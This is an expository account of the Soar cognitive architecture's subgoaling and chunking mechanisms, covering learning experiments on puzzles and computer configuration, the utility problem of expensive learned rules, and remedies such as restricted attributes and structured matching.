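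The subtraction program shows that gap. Its goal test checked only that every column had an answer, since a person doing subtraction doesn't know the correct answer beforehand. Lookahead could therefore stop at a wrong answer. Rosenbloom and colleagues had to advise Soar which operators to evaluate first, so that the first answer it found would be correct.

### Universal and automatic subgoaling

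Soar can set up a subgoal to choose an operator, carry one out, evaluate a result, or reach a state where an operator applies. It can do the same for choices of states and problem spaces, and for decisions that come up inside other subgoals. This ability to make any decision the object of a subgoal is called *universal subgoaling*. The General Problem Solver also created subproblems, but it couldn't treat its choice of operator as one.

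*The Soar Architecture* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) presents Soar as a system that implements universal subgoaling. Laird and colleagues describe the broader aim as letting an agent use whatever knowledge it has to control every aspect of its problem solving. Fixed code for choosing operators would work against this aim, because the agent could never use new knowledge to make the choice.

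*Automatic subgoaling* is the further rule that the architecture creates all subgoals, and only in response to an impasse. A system could have universal subgoaling without this rule if its programmer wrote productions that set up a subgoal for any decision that looked difficult, but the programmer would then have to foresee which decisions those were. Soar's productions cannot set up subgoals, because they can create preferences for problem spaces, states and operators, but the preference language has no way to propose a goal.

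Newell and colleagues considered automatic subgoaling the most novel feature of Soar. It also makes it easier to check whether a goal is still needed. Few AI systems of the time checked this continuously for every goal, because the checks took a lot of computation. Soar creates each subgoal for a particular failed decision, so the ordinary decision procedure can end the subgoal when that decision goes through.

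Automatic subgoaling depends on impasses, which reveal missing or contradictory preferences but not wrong ones. In the nine-production version of the puzzle, a slide that moves a tile into its goal position gets a best preference even when a solution requires a different slide. Soar then makes the wrong slide without reaching an impasse, so it doesn't open a subgoal to reconsider, though it can still recover later by backtracking.

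Rosenbloom and colleagues also noted that checking whether a complicated goal has been achieved, or whether a plan is still on course, may take real problem solving, but no impasse triggers it. A programmer can add an operator that explicitly calls for the check. They were unsure whether the architecture should create goals for these checks automatically.

### What keeps the stack from growing forever

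A new subgoal comes with a description of the impasse but no problem space to work in. If no production proposes one, the decision procedure has nothing to select and reaches another impasse. The next subgoal also starts without a problem space, so the same thing can happen again. Newell and colleagues warn that without suitable knowledge Soar can "fall into an infinitely deep series of impasses".

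They prevented this with 52 *default productions*, which apply to any task. For a tie, these propose the selection space and set up lookahead. If Soar still can't separate the candidates, the productions mark them all as indifferent, so Soar picks one at random. If an operator can't apply to the current state, the productions start a search for a state where it can, as with borrowing in subtraction. They also often give their own suggestions worst preferences, so that any more specialised suggestion wins.

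Soar's default response to a rejection impasse is to reject the choice one level up. If every slide from a board has failed, Soar rejects the board and returns to the previous one, which is ordinary backtracking. It does the same when it can't find an operator to propose. If there is nothing left above to reject, Soar stops.

The default productions make it harder to say how much of Soar's behaviour comes from the architecture. The fixed machinery guarantees that a subgoal appears, but these productions usually determine what Soar does about it. Rosenbloom and colleagues, whose version had 55 of them, acknowledged that one could count them as part of the architecture. They thought some of the knowledge in these productions had to be innate, but didn't know how much.

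### Where the goals come from

When the eight-puzzle run starts, working memory already contains the starting board, the desired board and a goal named "solve-eight-puzzle", which a programmer put there. Rosenbloom and colleagues list this among Soar's limits and say that a general intelligence would need motivations for choosing tasks on its own. Laird notes that more than thirty years later, the standard version of Soar still had no built-in source of reward, although an experimental version had used one.

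Every other goal exists to resolve an impasse. Once Soar has the missing preference, the subgoal ends, and the memory manager deletes everything in it except the results. A subgoal also ends if a change higher in the stack makes it irrelevant. The architecture doesn't record whether a subgoal succeeded or failed. A subgoal for carrying out an operator ends either when Soar produces the new state or when it rejects the operator.

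In Soar, a subtask such as configuring a cabinet is an operator, although it looks like a goal in the ordinary sense. A production proposes the operator, the decision procedure selects it, and a subgoal arises because no production can do the whole job at once. Questions that other systems treat as questions about goals, such as which of two subtasks to do first, therefore become choices between operators. Soar can work on a subtask for many steps, but the subgoal lasts only while the operator remains selected and unfinished.

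Laird describes an agent that is building a tower and can't decide which of several blocks to move, so it starts to work out the answer in a subgoal. If a person then takes away all the blocks but one, only one operator remains, and Soar removes the subgoal before its reasoning is finished.

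## Chunking and how search becomes skill

When a subgoal ends, Soar deletes nearly everything in it. Without a way to keep the result, it would have to repeat the same search at the next similar tie. *Chunking* turns the result into a new production, called a *chunk*, which supplies the answer in similar situations and so prevents the impasse. As Newell and colleagues point out, Soar opens a subgoal only when it lacks the knowledge to take the next step, so it has something to learn each time a subgoal ends. *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1984) first demonstrated the method in Soar on the eight puzzle, tic-tac-toe and part of the work of the expert system R1.

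### How Soar builds a chunk

The eight-puzzle run in which Soar imagined sliding the 6 down and scored the move +1 is enough to show the whole procedure.

While the subgoal is open, Soar keeps a trace of every production that adds something to working memory, listing the elements the production matched and those it added. Productions can fire for several goals at once, so Soar files each trace under the lowest goal in the stack that the production's conditions tested.

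When the subgoal ends, Soar identifies the results, which are the elements created in the subgoal that are linked to something above it. Here the only result is the score of +1. If a subgoal has several unrelated results, Soar builds a separate chunk for each, because a chunk with fewer conditions applies in more situations.

Soar then works backwards from the result. It finds the production that added the score and examines the elements that production matched. Those that existed before the subgoal become conditions of the chunk. If the subgoal created an element, such as the imagined board, Soar uses that element's trace to find the production that added it, then examines what that production matched in the same way. It repeats this until it has traced everything back to elements that existed before the subgoal.

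The tracing leaves out any line of search that Soar tried and abandoned, since nothing on that line contributed to the result. An earlier version of chunking lacked this step and turned everything the subgoal's productions had matched into a condition, so its chunks were too specific whenever the search had gone down a path that failed. The tracing also skips productions that only rank candidates, for instance by marking one slide as better than another. Rosenbloom and colleagues justify this by arguing that a ranking affects how quickly Soar reaches a result but not whether the result is correct.

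Soar then generalises the conditions. Every object in working memory has an *identifier*, an arbitrary label that Soar generates when it creates the object and will probably never use again. Soar replaces each identifier with a variable. It uses the same variable wherever an identifier recurs, and it requires different variables to match different objects. It leaves constants such as "blank" unchanged. Finally, Soar orders the conditions to speed up matching and adds the finished production to its long-term memory.

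In plain English, the chunk from sliding the 6 is:

> If Soar is evaluating a slide in the eight puzzle, and the tile that would move is next to the blank, and the blank is in the cell where that tile belongs on the goal board, then the score is +1.

This rule does not contain the number 6. To score the slide, Soar had to check that the tile next to the blank was the one that occupies the blank's cell on the goal board, which it could do without reading the tile's number. No trace contains a test of the number, so the chunk has none either and works for any tile and any cell. Newell and colleagues call this *implicit generalization* because the chunk leaves out whatever the problem solving did not test.

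Soar took five decision cycles to work out this score the first time. With the chunk in memory, the score appears as soon as Soar selects the operator that evaluates the slide. The larger subgoal, choosing between the three tied slides, also produces chunks. These compare the current board with the goal board and create preferences directly, so Soar makes the next such choice without a tie or lookahead.

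### Learning in the eight puzzle

Newell and colleagues ran Soar on one puzzle with and without chunking. It examined 20 states without chunking and 15 with it, because chunks from the early moves already helped with the later ones. When Soar solved the same puzzle again, it examined only the 10 states on its path to the goal, so it was no longer searching.

Soar might solve the same puzzle faster only because it had memorised it. The researchers therefore started again, let Soar learn on a puzzle with a different start, a different goal and no intermediate boards in common with the first, and then gave it the first puzzle with learning switched off. It examined 16 states, compared with 20 originally. Ten of those 20 were unavoidable on that path, so practice on the other puzzle had removed four of the ten unnecessary ones. This is good evidence that the chunks generalise, though the results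 come from single runs on a small puzzle, and both versions used the same operators and scoring rule.

Chunking came from research on human practice, and the group also tested it as a model of people. In a task devised by the psychologist Robert Seibel, a person rests ten fingers on ten buttons, sees some of ten lights come on, and presses the matching buttons as fast as possible. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 patterns with at least one light on. People's reaction times follow a power law,

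*T* = *aN*⁻ᵇ,

where *N* is the number of practice trials and *a* and *b* are positive constants. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion, so improvement is quick at first and then very slow. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of learning in Soar*, report that Soar reproduced this curve. For this they used a bottom-up form of chunking, which builds chunks only for subgoals that had no further subgoals, and they assumed that reaction time corresponds to the number of decision cycles. The slowing is what one would expect from this kind of learning, because chunks for small pieces of a task are useful often, while chunks for larger pieces are more specific and come up less.

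### Solving every eight puzzle with 61 rules

Hill climbing can get stuck on the eight puzzle because placing one tile often means temporarily moving tiles that are already correct. The computer scientist Richard Korf had solved this problem by putting the goals in a fixed order: first get the blank into place, then the blank and the first tile, then the blank and the first two tiles, and so on. For each goal and each possible position of the next tile, his program stored a *macro-operator*, a sequence of slides that moves the tile into place and leaves the earlier ones where they were.

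The complete table has 35 macro-operators. The blank can start in any of eight wrong cells, the first tile in any of seven that remain, the second in any of six, and so on down to two for the sixth tile, and

8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35.

The last two tiles need no entries because they must already be in place once all the others are. Legal slides can reach only half of all arrangements, and they can't reach the one in which only those two tiles are swapped.

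Newell and colleagues gave Soar two problem spaces, one whose operators slid single tiles and one whose operators were Korf's goals. No production could carry out such a goal in one step, so each attempt led to an impasse and a search among the slides. The chunks learned from that search were search-control rules that selected the right slide at each board along the way. When Soar placed the first tile, its choices didn't depend on the numbers of the tiles not yet placed, so the chunks didn't test those numbers and applied to a huge number of boards.

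Newell and colleagues calculate that the table would need 170 productions if the macro-operators shared none, while Steier and colleagues give 230. But different sequences often pass through situations that require the same slide for the same reason, and one production can cover them all. This sharing reduced the total to 112.

The states in that version were two-dimensional arrays, with a tile number in each cell. To find the tiles next to the blank, a production had to read their numbers and absolute positions, so both ended up in the chunk's conditions. In a second version, the states directly recorded which cells were adjacent and each tile's position relative to where it belonged. This change and a test that checked progress toward the goal step by step reduced the total to 61. A rule learned while placing tile 3 in the top right corner now also worked for tile 5 in the bottom right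 corner, because the blank's path is the same except for a quarter turn. Given a suitable set of problems, Soar learned the whole table in three trials.

With 61 rules instead of a table of 181,440 entries, Soar could solve the puzzle from any reachable board without searching, although not always by the shortest route. This is the most impressive result of the early learning experiments, but people contributed a lot to it. Korf's analysis supplied the order of the goals, and the researchers built the two problem spaces and chose the practice problems. A person also came up with the better description of the board that reduced the number of rules from 112 to 61.

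### Learning to configure computers

R1-Soar tested chunking on a commercial task. It was a partial rebuild of R1, covering about 16% of the original's functions at first and about 25% in a later version. Instead of R1's thousands of specialised rules, the researchers gave R1-Soar the basic physical operations of configuring a computer, such as putting a module into a slot, without any advice about which operation to prefer. They then added advice by hand in two stages and ran each version on one small order, with and without chunking.

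| Search-control rules written by hand | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Chunks learned | Decisions on repeating the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

In the first column of results, two search-control rules removed most of the search, cutting the number of decisions from 1,731 to 243 and the running time from about 29 minutes to four. Eight more rules brought the search control up to the level of the original R1. The system then had 242 productions in total, compared with 3,300 in R1, though R1 covered a far larger job.

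The 485 decisions in the next column are the best evidence of learning, because Soar had never seen the order before. It reached that figure by reusing results from early parts of the order in later parts. Even so, the two handwritten rules did better on a first attempt than chunking, which added 59 rules because chunks are more specific than the rules a person would write. The seven decisions in the last column are just the steps the task requires. Soar had just completed the same order, so the figure shows that it could remember a solution, not that it could configure other computers.

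A later test used 15 typical orders with 2 to 15 components each. The version tested already had 27 search-control rules and did little searching, so it had less to learn. The researchers ran all 15 orders five times, turned on bottom-up chunking only for the second and fourth passes, and let the chunks accumulate from one order to the next.

The first pass took 1,583 decisions in total. The second, when learning was first turned on, took 1,361, or 14% fewer. With the chunks from that pass in memory, the third took 812, 49% fewer than the first. The fourth also took 812, but the chunks it added cut the final pass to 261, 84% fewer than the first. By then, 11 of the 15 orders took only nine decisions each, and the number of productions had grown from 314 to 444. Decision counts leave out the time spent matching the extra productions, which seriously slowed some later systems.

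The 84% is easy to misread because from the third pass onwards Soar was repeating orders it had already processed. Only the second pass shows how learning affected orders Soar had not yet learned from, and Newell and colleagues attribute most of the 14% saving in that pass to repetition within a single order. Chunks from one order had little effect on the others, and some did harm because they were too general and occasionally sent Soar down the wrong path, which took time to recover from.

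Newell and colleagues advised caution about the details of this test and said that one reason for the poor transfer was their own handwritten rules. Many of these rules checked for a particular number when they could have compared two quantities. If a rule checks that a box has exactly nine free slots, any chunk based on it will also require nine free slots. A rule that compared free slots with needed slots would lead to a chunk for boxes of any size. The test therefore probably understates what chunking could do with better rules, but it also shows that transfer depends on how well people write them.

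Transfer was better in Cypress-Soar, which designed sorting algorithms. Each of its three algorithms splits a list into smaller lists and eventually must handle lists of one item or none. Once Soar had designed the step that handles these short lists for one algorithm, it could reuse it for the other two. Steier and colleagues report that chunks of this kind reduced the number of decisions needed for the other designs by 10% to 20%.

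### One mechanism for all learning

Soon after adding chunking to Soar, the group adopted the hypothesis that chunking was sufficient for all learning. Steier and colleagues write that they did so "at first tentatively, but then with increasing commitment". They had not tried to test the hypothesis definitively, partly because nobody had a well-founded list of the kinds of learning. They offered a growing collection of examples in which the learning mechanism stayed the same and the variety came from the problem solving.

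One Soar program solved simple algebraic equations and asked a person for help when it could not choose between operators. If the person recommended one, the program checked the advice by working through it, which produced a chunk that settled the choice in future. Another program read descriptions of the eight puzzle and the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle in simplified English. It followed a description step by step the first time, and chunking turned this into rules nearly identical to those a programmer would have written. This was a first step toward acquiring new tasks automatically, an ability Newell and colleagues had listed as missing from Soar.

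An obvious objection to chunking is that it only compiles knowledge Soar already has. Everything in a chunk comes from productions that fired in the subgoal, so with enough time Soar could have reached the same result without the chunk. The same objection applies to *explanation-based generalization*, a method that other researchers developed independently and that Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) described. Most earlier concept-learning methods compared many examples to find what they had in common. An explanation-based program can learn from one example because it uses its existing knowledge to prove why the example belongs to the concept. Given a red mug, the program might prove from the handle, flat base and open top that people can drink from it. It then keeps those features and drops the colour, which the proof never used, just as the eight-puzzle chunk drops the number on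 the tile.

Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, call chunking "similar to but not the same as" explanation-based generalization. A Soar problem space supplies the background knowledge, and the trace of a subgoal serves as the proof. Steier and colleagues report that Soar learned nearly the same concepts as the standard programs on several of their examples. Ellman's survey of the field, *Explanation-Based Learning* (1987), also classes Soar as explanation-based learning, in a section on chunking.

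The two methods generalise in slightly different ways. Chunking starts from the particular objects in the trace and replaces each with a variable. Suppose Soar plans a trip for someone who lives and works in the same town. Home and workplace have the same identifier, so they get the same variable, and the chunk will not apply to anyone who lives and works in different towns, even though the plan may not have depended on the coincidence. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) describe a variant of Soar that avoids this problem. It goes back to the general rules behind the trace, gives each its own variables, and links two variables only where one rule's conclusion satisfies another's condition. The original scheme is cruder, but its mistakes at this step make a chunk too narrow, which is safer than making it too broad.

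The objection that chunking only compiles existing knowledge is weaker than it may seem, because a system with limited time benefits greatly from 61 rules that give the next slide immediately, even if it could have found each slide by searching. Getting faster at something one can already work out slowly is also a large part of human skill. The objection does show that compilation can't account for all learning, since a system also has to learn things that don't follow from what it knows, such as a stranger's name.

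Compilation also preserves mistakes. The scoring rule for the eight puzzle looks only one slide ahead, so it doesn't always distinguish a short route from a long one. Newell and colleagues acknowledge that any imperfections in the rule carry over into chunks based on it, so practice makes Soar faster but no better at identifying promising boards.

### Chunks that apply too widely

Soar sometimes learns incorrect chunks from correct problem solving. Steier and colleagues trace most or all of these cases to subgoals whose result depends on Soar having run out of things to do. Their example is finding the highest number in a set by comparing each number with the highest so far. The search is complete when no numbers remain, and Soar detects this by reaching an impasse.

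Suppose Soar has to find the largest number in a set containing 4, 9 and 7. It correctly returns 9, and the conditions of the chunk it learns include the three numbers it compared. But the answer also depended on there being no other number in the set. No production matched that fact, so chunking can't trace it and leaves it out of the conditions. If Soar later meets a set containing 4, 9, 7 and 12, the chunk will match and wrongly return 9.

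To build a correct chunk, Soar would have to work out why no further production had fired and add those reasons as conditions. Steier and colleagues thought this might be possible in principle but would take far too much computation, and that the resulting chunk could be slower than the search it replaced. They left the conditions out and looked for ways to recover from the errors this caused.

Recovery is difficult because the chunk prevents the impasse that would have triggered a new search. Before learning, Soar would have compared all four numbers and found the 12. After learning, it answers immediately without searching further. By 1989, Rosenbloom and colleagues described Soar as relying on its past experience until this led to an error, then trying something different. But this works only if the error becomes apparent, and a wrong answer can go unnoticed for a long time.

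Steier and colleagues also listed kinds of learning that Soar had not yet shown. No Soar system with more than a thousand rules had learned while working on very difficult problems. Soar could reuse the solution to a simpler problem directly but could not adapt one that almost fitted, and nothing it learned in one problem space had carried over to another. It also had not created a completely new representation of a task. In a model of how children come to understand a balance beam, Soar did build new problem spaces, but the researchers had to design the possible changes in advance. The failure to create new representations is especially important because the macro-operator experiment showed how much a good representation helps chunking.

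### Learning facts from outside

Soar learns only from its own problem solving, so the Soar group developed *data chunking*, a way of using the ordinary chunking mechanism to put facts it is told into long-term memory. Rosenbloom and colleagues explain it using a memory experiment in which Soar sees a list of nonsense words, including "gaf".

Soar can learn to recognise the word "gaf" fairly easily. It examines the word in a subgoal and returns "seen before". The resulting chunk has "gaf" in its conditions and "seen before" in its action, so it fires whenever the word appears again.

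Recall is harder because Soar has to produce "gaf" when the word is not present. The chunk must therefore have the word in its action but not in its conditions. If Soar copies the word in a subgoal, chunking traces the copy back to the original and builds the rule "if 'gaf' is present, produce 'gaf'", which is useless for recall.

Soar solves this by building the word from parts it already has. The researchers gave it the ability to generate the 26 letters, so it can assemble any string of them in a subgoal. Comparing the result with the displayed word would show whether it is the right string, but would also put that word back into the conditions. Soar instead uses the recognition chunk, which matches the string Soar has just built. Because that string did not exist before the subgoal, the test adds no condition about the displayed word.

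There are 26³ = 17,576 strings of three letters, and trying them blindly would be very slow. Soar therefore uses the displayed word to choose which letter to try next, but only by ranking the candidates. The tracing skips rankings, so the displayed word can guide the search without becoming a condition of the final chunk, which can then produce "gaf" when the word isn't displayed.

This answers the objection that chunking can't store anything new. Soar could have generated "gaf" beforehand, but it could equally have generated thousands of other strings, and nothing it knew implied that this one was on the list. The chunk preserves that information, which came from outside. However, the method needs a stock of primitive parts, so it can't store anything that Soar has no way to build.

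The researchers met more difficulties when they moved from word lists to facts such as "Fido is a dog". A fact should be available in many situations, but a chunk with no conditions fires in all of them. If Soar stored every fact this way, each decision would fill working memory with true but irrelevant statements. Rosenbloom and colleagues had Soar sort objects by the letters in their names. If Soar has already stored Fred and then reads about Fido, the name first retrieves Fred. Soar detects that the third letter is *d*, not *e*, and learns a rule that rejects Fred and retrieves Fido when *d* is in that position. As Soar learns more names, these rules form a branching network that leads from a partial description to a single object.

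Learning pairs of words caused a different problem. Suppose Soar has to learn that the response to "gaf" is "bej". To refer to "bej", Soar first has to retrieve the word from the network, perhaps by its first letter. The tracing includes this step, so the new chunk produces "bej" only if a *b* is already present, but Soar needs to recall the response from "gaf" alone. The researchers solved this by having the chunk produce a description of the response, such as "begins with *b*", which Soar then uses to look up the full word in a second pass through the network.

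Rosenbloom and colleagues admitted that the problem solver "must be put through a number of contortions" to learn facts in this way. But they also saw some merit in it, because Soar can't store an experience without reconstructing it from things it already knows, so storing it always involves at least a little understanding. In 1988 Rosenbloom had proposed a related hypothesis, that memorising by rote, generalising from examples and explanation-based learning are all variations on one process of reconstructing knowledge. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) took a step towards implementing this by giving Soar a general ability to memorise by rote, so that it would not need a separate version for each new task.

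Adding a second mechanism that stored facts directly would have been simpler, but Rosenbloom and colleagues gave two reasons for not doing so. A new mechanism has to work with all the existing ones, and the number of possible interactions can grow exponentially as mechanisms accumulate. They also thought adding one too soon would prevent them from finding out how much chunking could do. Both are sensible reasons for a research group, but the second also meant that the difficulties of data chunking could continue for years without counting as evidence against the idea of a single learning mechanism.

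## When learned rules cost more than the search they replace

Early researchers on chunking mostly counted decisions, and a chunk saves decisions whenever it prevents an impasse. But Soar also takes time to determine which productions apply, and every new chunk adds to that work. Tambe and Newell showed in *Some Chunks Are Expensive* (1988) that a single chunk can add so much work that each step takes far longer. In the worst cases, Soar takes more time after learning even though it needs fewer steps.

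### Matching as blind search

The *matcher* is the part of Soar that compares productions with working memory. It looks for values of a production's variables that satisfy all its conditions together, building them up one condition at a time.

Suppose Soar is on a large grid and good search-control rules guide it to a square six steps away. It considers four moves at each step and makes one of them, so it looks at 24 moves in all. The chunk it learns says roughly:

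> If Soar is at square *a*, and *b* is next to *a*, *c* next to *b*, *d* next to *c*, *e* next to *d*, *f* next to *e*, and the goal square next to *f*, then prefer moving from *a* to *b*.

Four squares are next to *a*, so the matcher starts four partial matches, or *tokens*, one for each possible *b*. Each of these squares has four neighbours, which makes 16 tokens for the second link. By the sixth link there are 4⁶ = 4,096, and the total is

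4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460.

Only at the end does the matcher discard the paths that finish on the wrong square. This count follows a simplified model by Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, which ignores the edges of the grid and includes paths that double back. In general, if each of *D* linked conditions has *B* possible matches, the matcher builds

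*B* + *B*² + … + *Bᴰ*

tokens, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of links.

Soar can cut short a search in a problem space because its productions can encode preferences among operators and the search can stop at the first solution. The matcher, however, finds every way of satisfying a production's conditions, and none of Soar's knowledge can guide it or stop it early. In the grid, learning therefore turns what Newell calls problem search into knowledge search, which Soar can't control.

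### Measured slowdowns

Tambe and colleagues measured eight small Soar tasks before and after chunking. They timed the matching and counted actions, which are the individual changes that productions make when they fire. In the last column of the table, a number below 1 means that matching took longer after learning.

| Task | Chunks learned | Actions: times fewer | Time per action: times longer | Overall speed-up in matching |
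|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 11 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 0.99 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 | 16 | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.27 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.16 |
| Water jugs | 11 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.22 |
| Farmer crossing a river | 14 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.04 |

Learning only five chunks made Soar four times slower on the magic square. In the eight puzzle, the favourite example of successful chunking, the extra matching cancelled out everything saved by taking fewer actions. Tambe and colleagues had also shrunk the first four problems, because the full versions would have been intractable after chunking. Their "two queens" problem reduced the usual queens puzzle to two pieces on a three-by-three board.

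However, these four were the only cases they found among several dozen Soar tasks, though three more turned up soon afterwards. Expensive chunks were rare, but they were a serious problem for a system that was supposed to learn continuously without supervision.

The main cause of the slowdown was branching, as in the grid, and long rules contributed only a little. The eight-puzzle chunks averaged 34 conditions, partly because they compared tiles on the current board with tiles on the goal board. When the researchers had the states record directly whether each tile was in place, the average fell to 22 and the slowdown per action fell from nearly sevenfold to fourfold. Across all eight tasks, however, chunks that were slow to match averaged 23 conditions and fast ones averaged 18, too small a difference to explain the results.

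The order of the conditions also mattered, since a good order eliminates bad candidates early. Tambe and colleagues wrote a program that found the best order. Matching the expensive chunks then took one-half to one-third as much work, but the program could take an hour to order the conditions of one production.

No improvement to the matcher could solve the problem completely. The conditions of a chunk can describe any network of linked objects, and matching it means finding a copy of that network in working memory. This is the subgraph isomorphism problem, which is *NP-hard*. Every known method for solving it takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this. Adding processors doesn't remove the difficulty either, because making a chunk slightly longer can cancel the gain from any fixed number of them.

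### One value per attribute

The matcher branches when an attribute has several values at once. Each square in the grid had a single attribute, "connected", with four neighbours as its values. Tambe and colleagues proposed banning multi-valued attributes. Each square would instead have four attributes (up, down, left and right), each with one neighbour as its value.

A chunk for a six-step path then has to name each direction, such as up, right, up, right, up, right. The matcher finds only one candidate at each link, so it builds six tokens. In general, the work of matching a chunk grows only in proportion to its number of conditions. Chunks learned under the restriction also obey it, so learning can't reintroduce the problem.

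The new chunk is much less general, because it covers only one route to one relative position. A six-step path can end on 49 different squares, so covering them all takes 49 chunks, which need 49 × 6 = 294 tokens to match. The single general chunk needs 5,460 tokens because it finds all 4,096 paths to those squares, when one path to each would be enough.

This saving depends on many paths leading to the same place. In a branching tree, only one path leads to each endpoint, so the general chunk does no redundant matching. Covering every endpoint with specific chunks then takes just as much matching and requires exponentially many chunks. The restriction still helps because Soar learns each branch only when it encounters it, so the amount of matching rises gradually and never jumps after Soar learns a single chunk.

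Tambe and colleagues let the restricted version keep learning until its chunks covered as much as the unrestricted ones. This took 86 chunks instead of 11 on the eight puzzle. The restricted version's running time fell from 26.7 seconds before learning to 8.9 after it, while the unrestricted version's rose from 28.7 seconds to 34.6. On the magic square, the restricted version needed no extra chunks, and its time fell from 12.6 seconds to 2.7. These runs repeated problems the program had already solved, and the researchers chose the extra practice problems by hand. A fairer test used 20 random eight-puzzle problems with learning on throughout. The restricted version made more decisions but took less time on every problem.

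The restriction also makes tasks harder to describe. To represent three blocks on a table, a programmer has to put them in a list, where the first points to the second and the second to the third, instead of making them three values of the attribute "block". Soar then has to work through the list with operators until it learns chunks for each position. Tambe and colleagues expected to spend a week or two converting R1-Soar, which by then had about 450 productions, but needed only two days. However, R1-Soar used only four attributes with multiple values and had never formed expensive chunks, so the conversion is weak evidence of how the remedy would work on a large task that needed it.

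As a side benefit, the restriction allowed for a specialised matcher, Uni-Rete, which takes advantage of each attribute having only one value (Tambe and Kalp, 1992, *An Efficient Algorithm for Production Systems with Linear-Time Match*).

### Minton's test of whether a rule pays

Steven Minton had met the same difficulty in PRODIGY, another problem solver developed at Carnegie Mellon, which used explanation-based learning to acquire search-control rules. In *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) wrote that the benefits of such a rule must, over time, outweigh the effort of testing whether it applies. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, warned that learned rules may not meet this condition in practice. The general finding that learned rules can take more effort to match than they save became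 known as the *utility problem*.

PRODIGY has to test a rule at many steps where it doesn't apply. Suppose the test takes 8 milliseconds, and the rule saves 100 milliseconds on the one step in twenty where it does apply. The rule saves an average of 5 milliseconds a step, so PRODIGY would be faster without it, even though the rule is correct and sometimes very useful. Zito-Wolf (1991), in a *Book Review* of Minton's work, describes a rule's utility as the search time it saves minus the time spent using it.

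Minton's remedy was to simplify the conditions of new rules so they were faster to match, then estimate whether each rule saved more time than matching it took, and discard those that didn't. This worked well in his test domains, but others found problem spaces where learning still failed to help. Etzioni (1990) argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that the method depends on finding explanations that are not recursive. The explanation behind the grid chunk is recursive, because reaching the goal from one square depends on reaching it from the next. Etzioni also predicted that a program could sometimes do as well as PRODIGY's learning just by analysing the definition of the problem space. That suggests that some of the benefit came from reorganising what the programmer had written, which requires no practice.

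Gratch and DeJong's system COMPOSER replaced Minton's estimates with a statistical test and added a rule only if it was very likely to improve performance.

Soar's designers could have adopted a filter of this kind, but Tambe and colleagues rejected it on principle. Soar can't examine its own productions, so it can't judge them by ordinary problem solving. Fixed code in the architecture would have to judge them instead, and Soar's designers wanted to avoid fixed code that makes choices with too little knowledge. Their example was a time limit on matching, which might cut off a production just when Soar needs it to control a critical device. This fit the rest of Soar's design, but it ruled out a simple safeguard that another system already used.

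### Keeping a rule as cheap as its lesson

Restricting the attributes limits the computation needed to match every production. A weaker guarantee would be enough to make learning safe: using a rule never takes more computation than the problem solving it came from. In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom looked for the points in the learning process where this guarantee fails. They treated learning as a series of small changes that turn a record of problem solving into a rule, and measured the computation needed for matching after each change. They mostly used the variant of Soar with explanation-based learning in place of ordinary chunking.

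They found that learned rules needed more computation when learning discarded information about how the original search had run. For example, chunking loses search control because it leaves out productions that only rank candidates. In the grid, those rankings kept Soar on a single path. Without them in its conditions, the chunk covers more cases, but the matcher has to try every path.

Learned rules also lost the benefit of merging duplicate results. If Soar reaches the same intermediate result in two ways, it can continue from a single copy, but the matcher for a learned rule may process both separately.

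The remaining loss came from flattening the explanation into one list of conditions. Suppose one part of an explanation has five possible matches and an independent part has four. Matching them separately produces nine tokens. In a flat list, the matcher may pair every match of the first part with every match of the second before it finishes matching either part, which produces 5 × 4 = 20 tokens. Further parts multiply the number again.

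Kim and Rosenbloom tested the effect of structure alone by keeping the search control in both learning versions. On twelve grid problems with three-step paths, the average time was 0.46 seconds without learning, 1.42 with flat rules, and 0.34 when the matcher followed the structure of the original problem solving. A single condition in one flat rule produced 2,916 tokens, while no condition in the structured version of that rule produced more than four.

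The magic square was a harder test. A flat rule produced more than eight million tokens, and the program ran out of memory before it finished learning from the first part of the problem. With structured rules, the average time for each part fell from 4.51 seconds before learning to 0.50 seconds after.

Kim and Rosenbloom proved that when all three kinds of information are restored, using a learned rule takes no more computation than the problem solving it replaces. Kim's thesis (1996) reports that problems consistently took less time after learning in the domains she tested, which were again small puzzles. The guarantee is only relative, so if the original productions were slow to match, the learned ones may be too.

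This method also makes rules somewhat more specific, though less so than banning attributes with several values. It causes a problem for data chunking, which relied on keeping rankings out of a chunk's conditions. If the rankings become conditions, Soar can recall a word such as "gaf" only when the word is already present.

### Matching 100,000 rules

A system can also slow down because it has learned a huge number of rules, though each takes little time to match. Selective learning avoids this by keeping the number small, but that is a poor solution for a system meant to acquire vast amounts of knowledge. Robert Doorenbos, a student of Newell's, set out to keep systems fast even with large numbers of rules.

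He started from Rete, the matcher Soar already used. Rete turns the conditions of all the productions into a network, so that productions with conditions in common can share the work of matching them. It also stores partial matches, so it doesn't have to recompute them all when a few facts in working memory change. Each *join node* in the network combines partial matches of the earlier conditions with facts that fit the next one.

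In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, Doorenbos (1993) studied several Soar systems, including one that learned 113,938 rules, the most any AI system had learned at the time. Rete slowed down as these systems grew, partly because each change to working memory affected more rules. Much of the resulting work was useless because Rete activated every join node that might use a new fact, including nodes with no partial match to combine it with.

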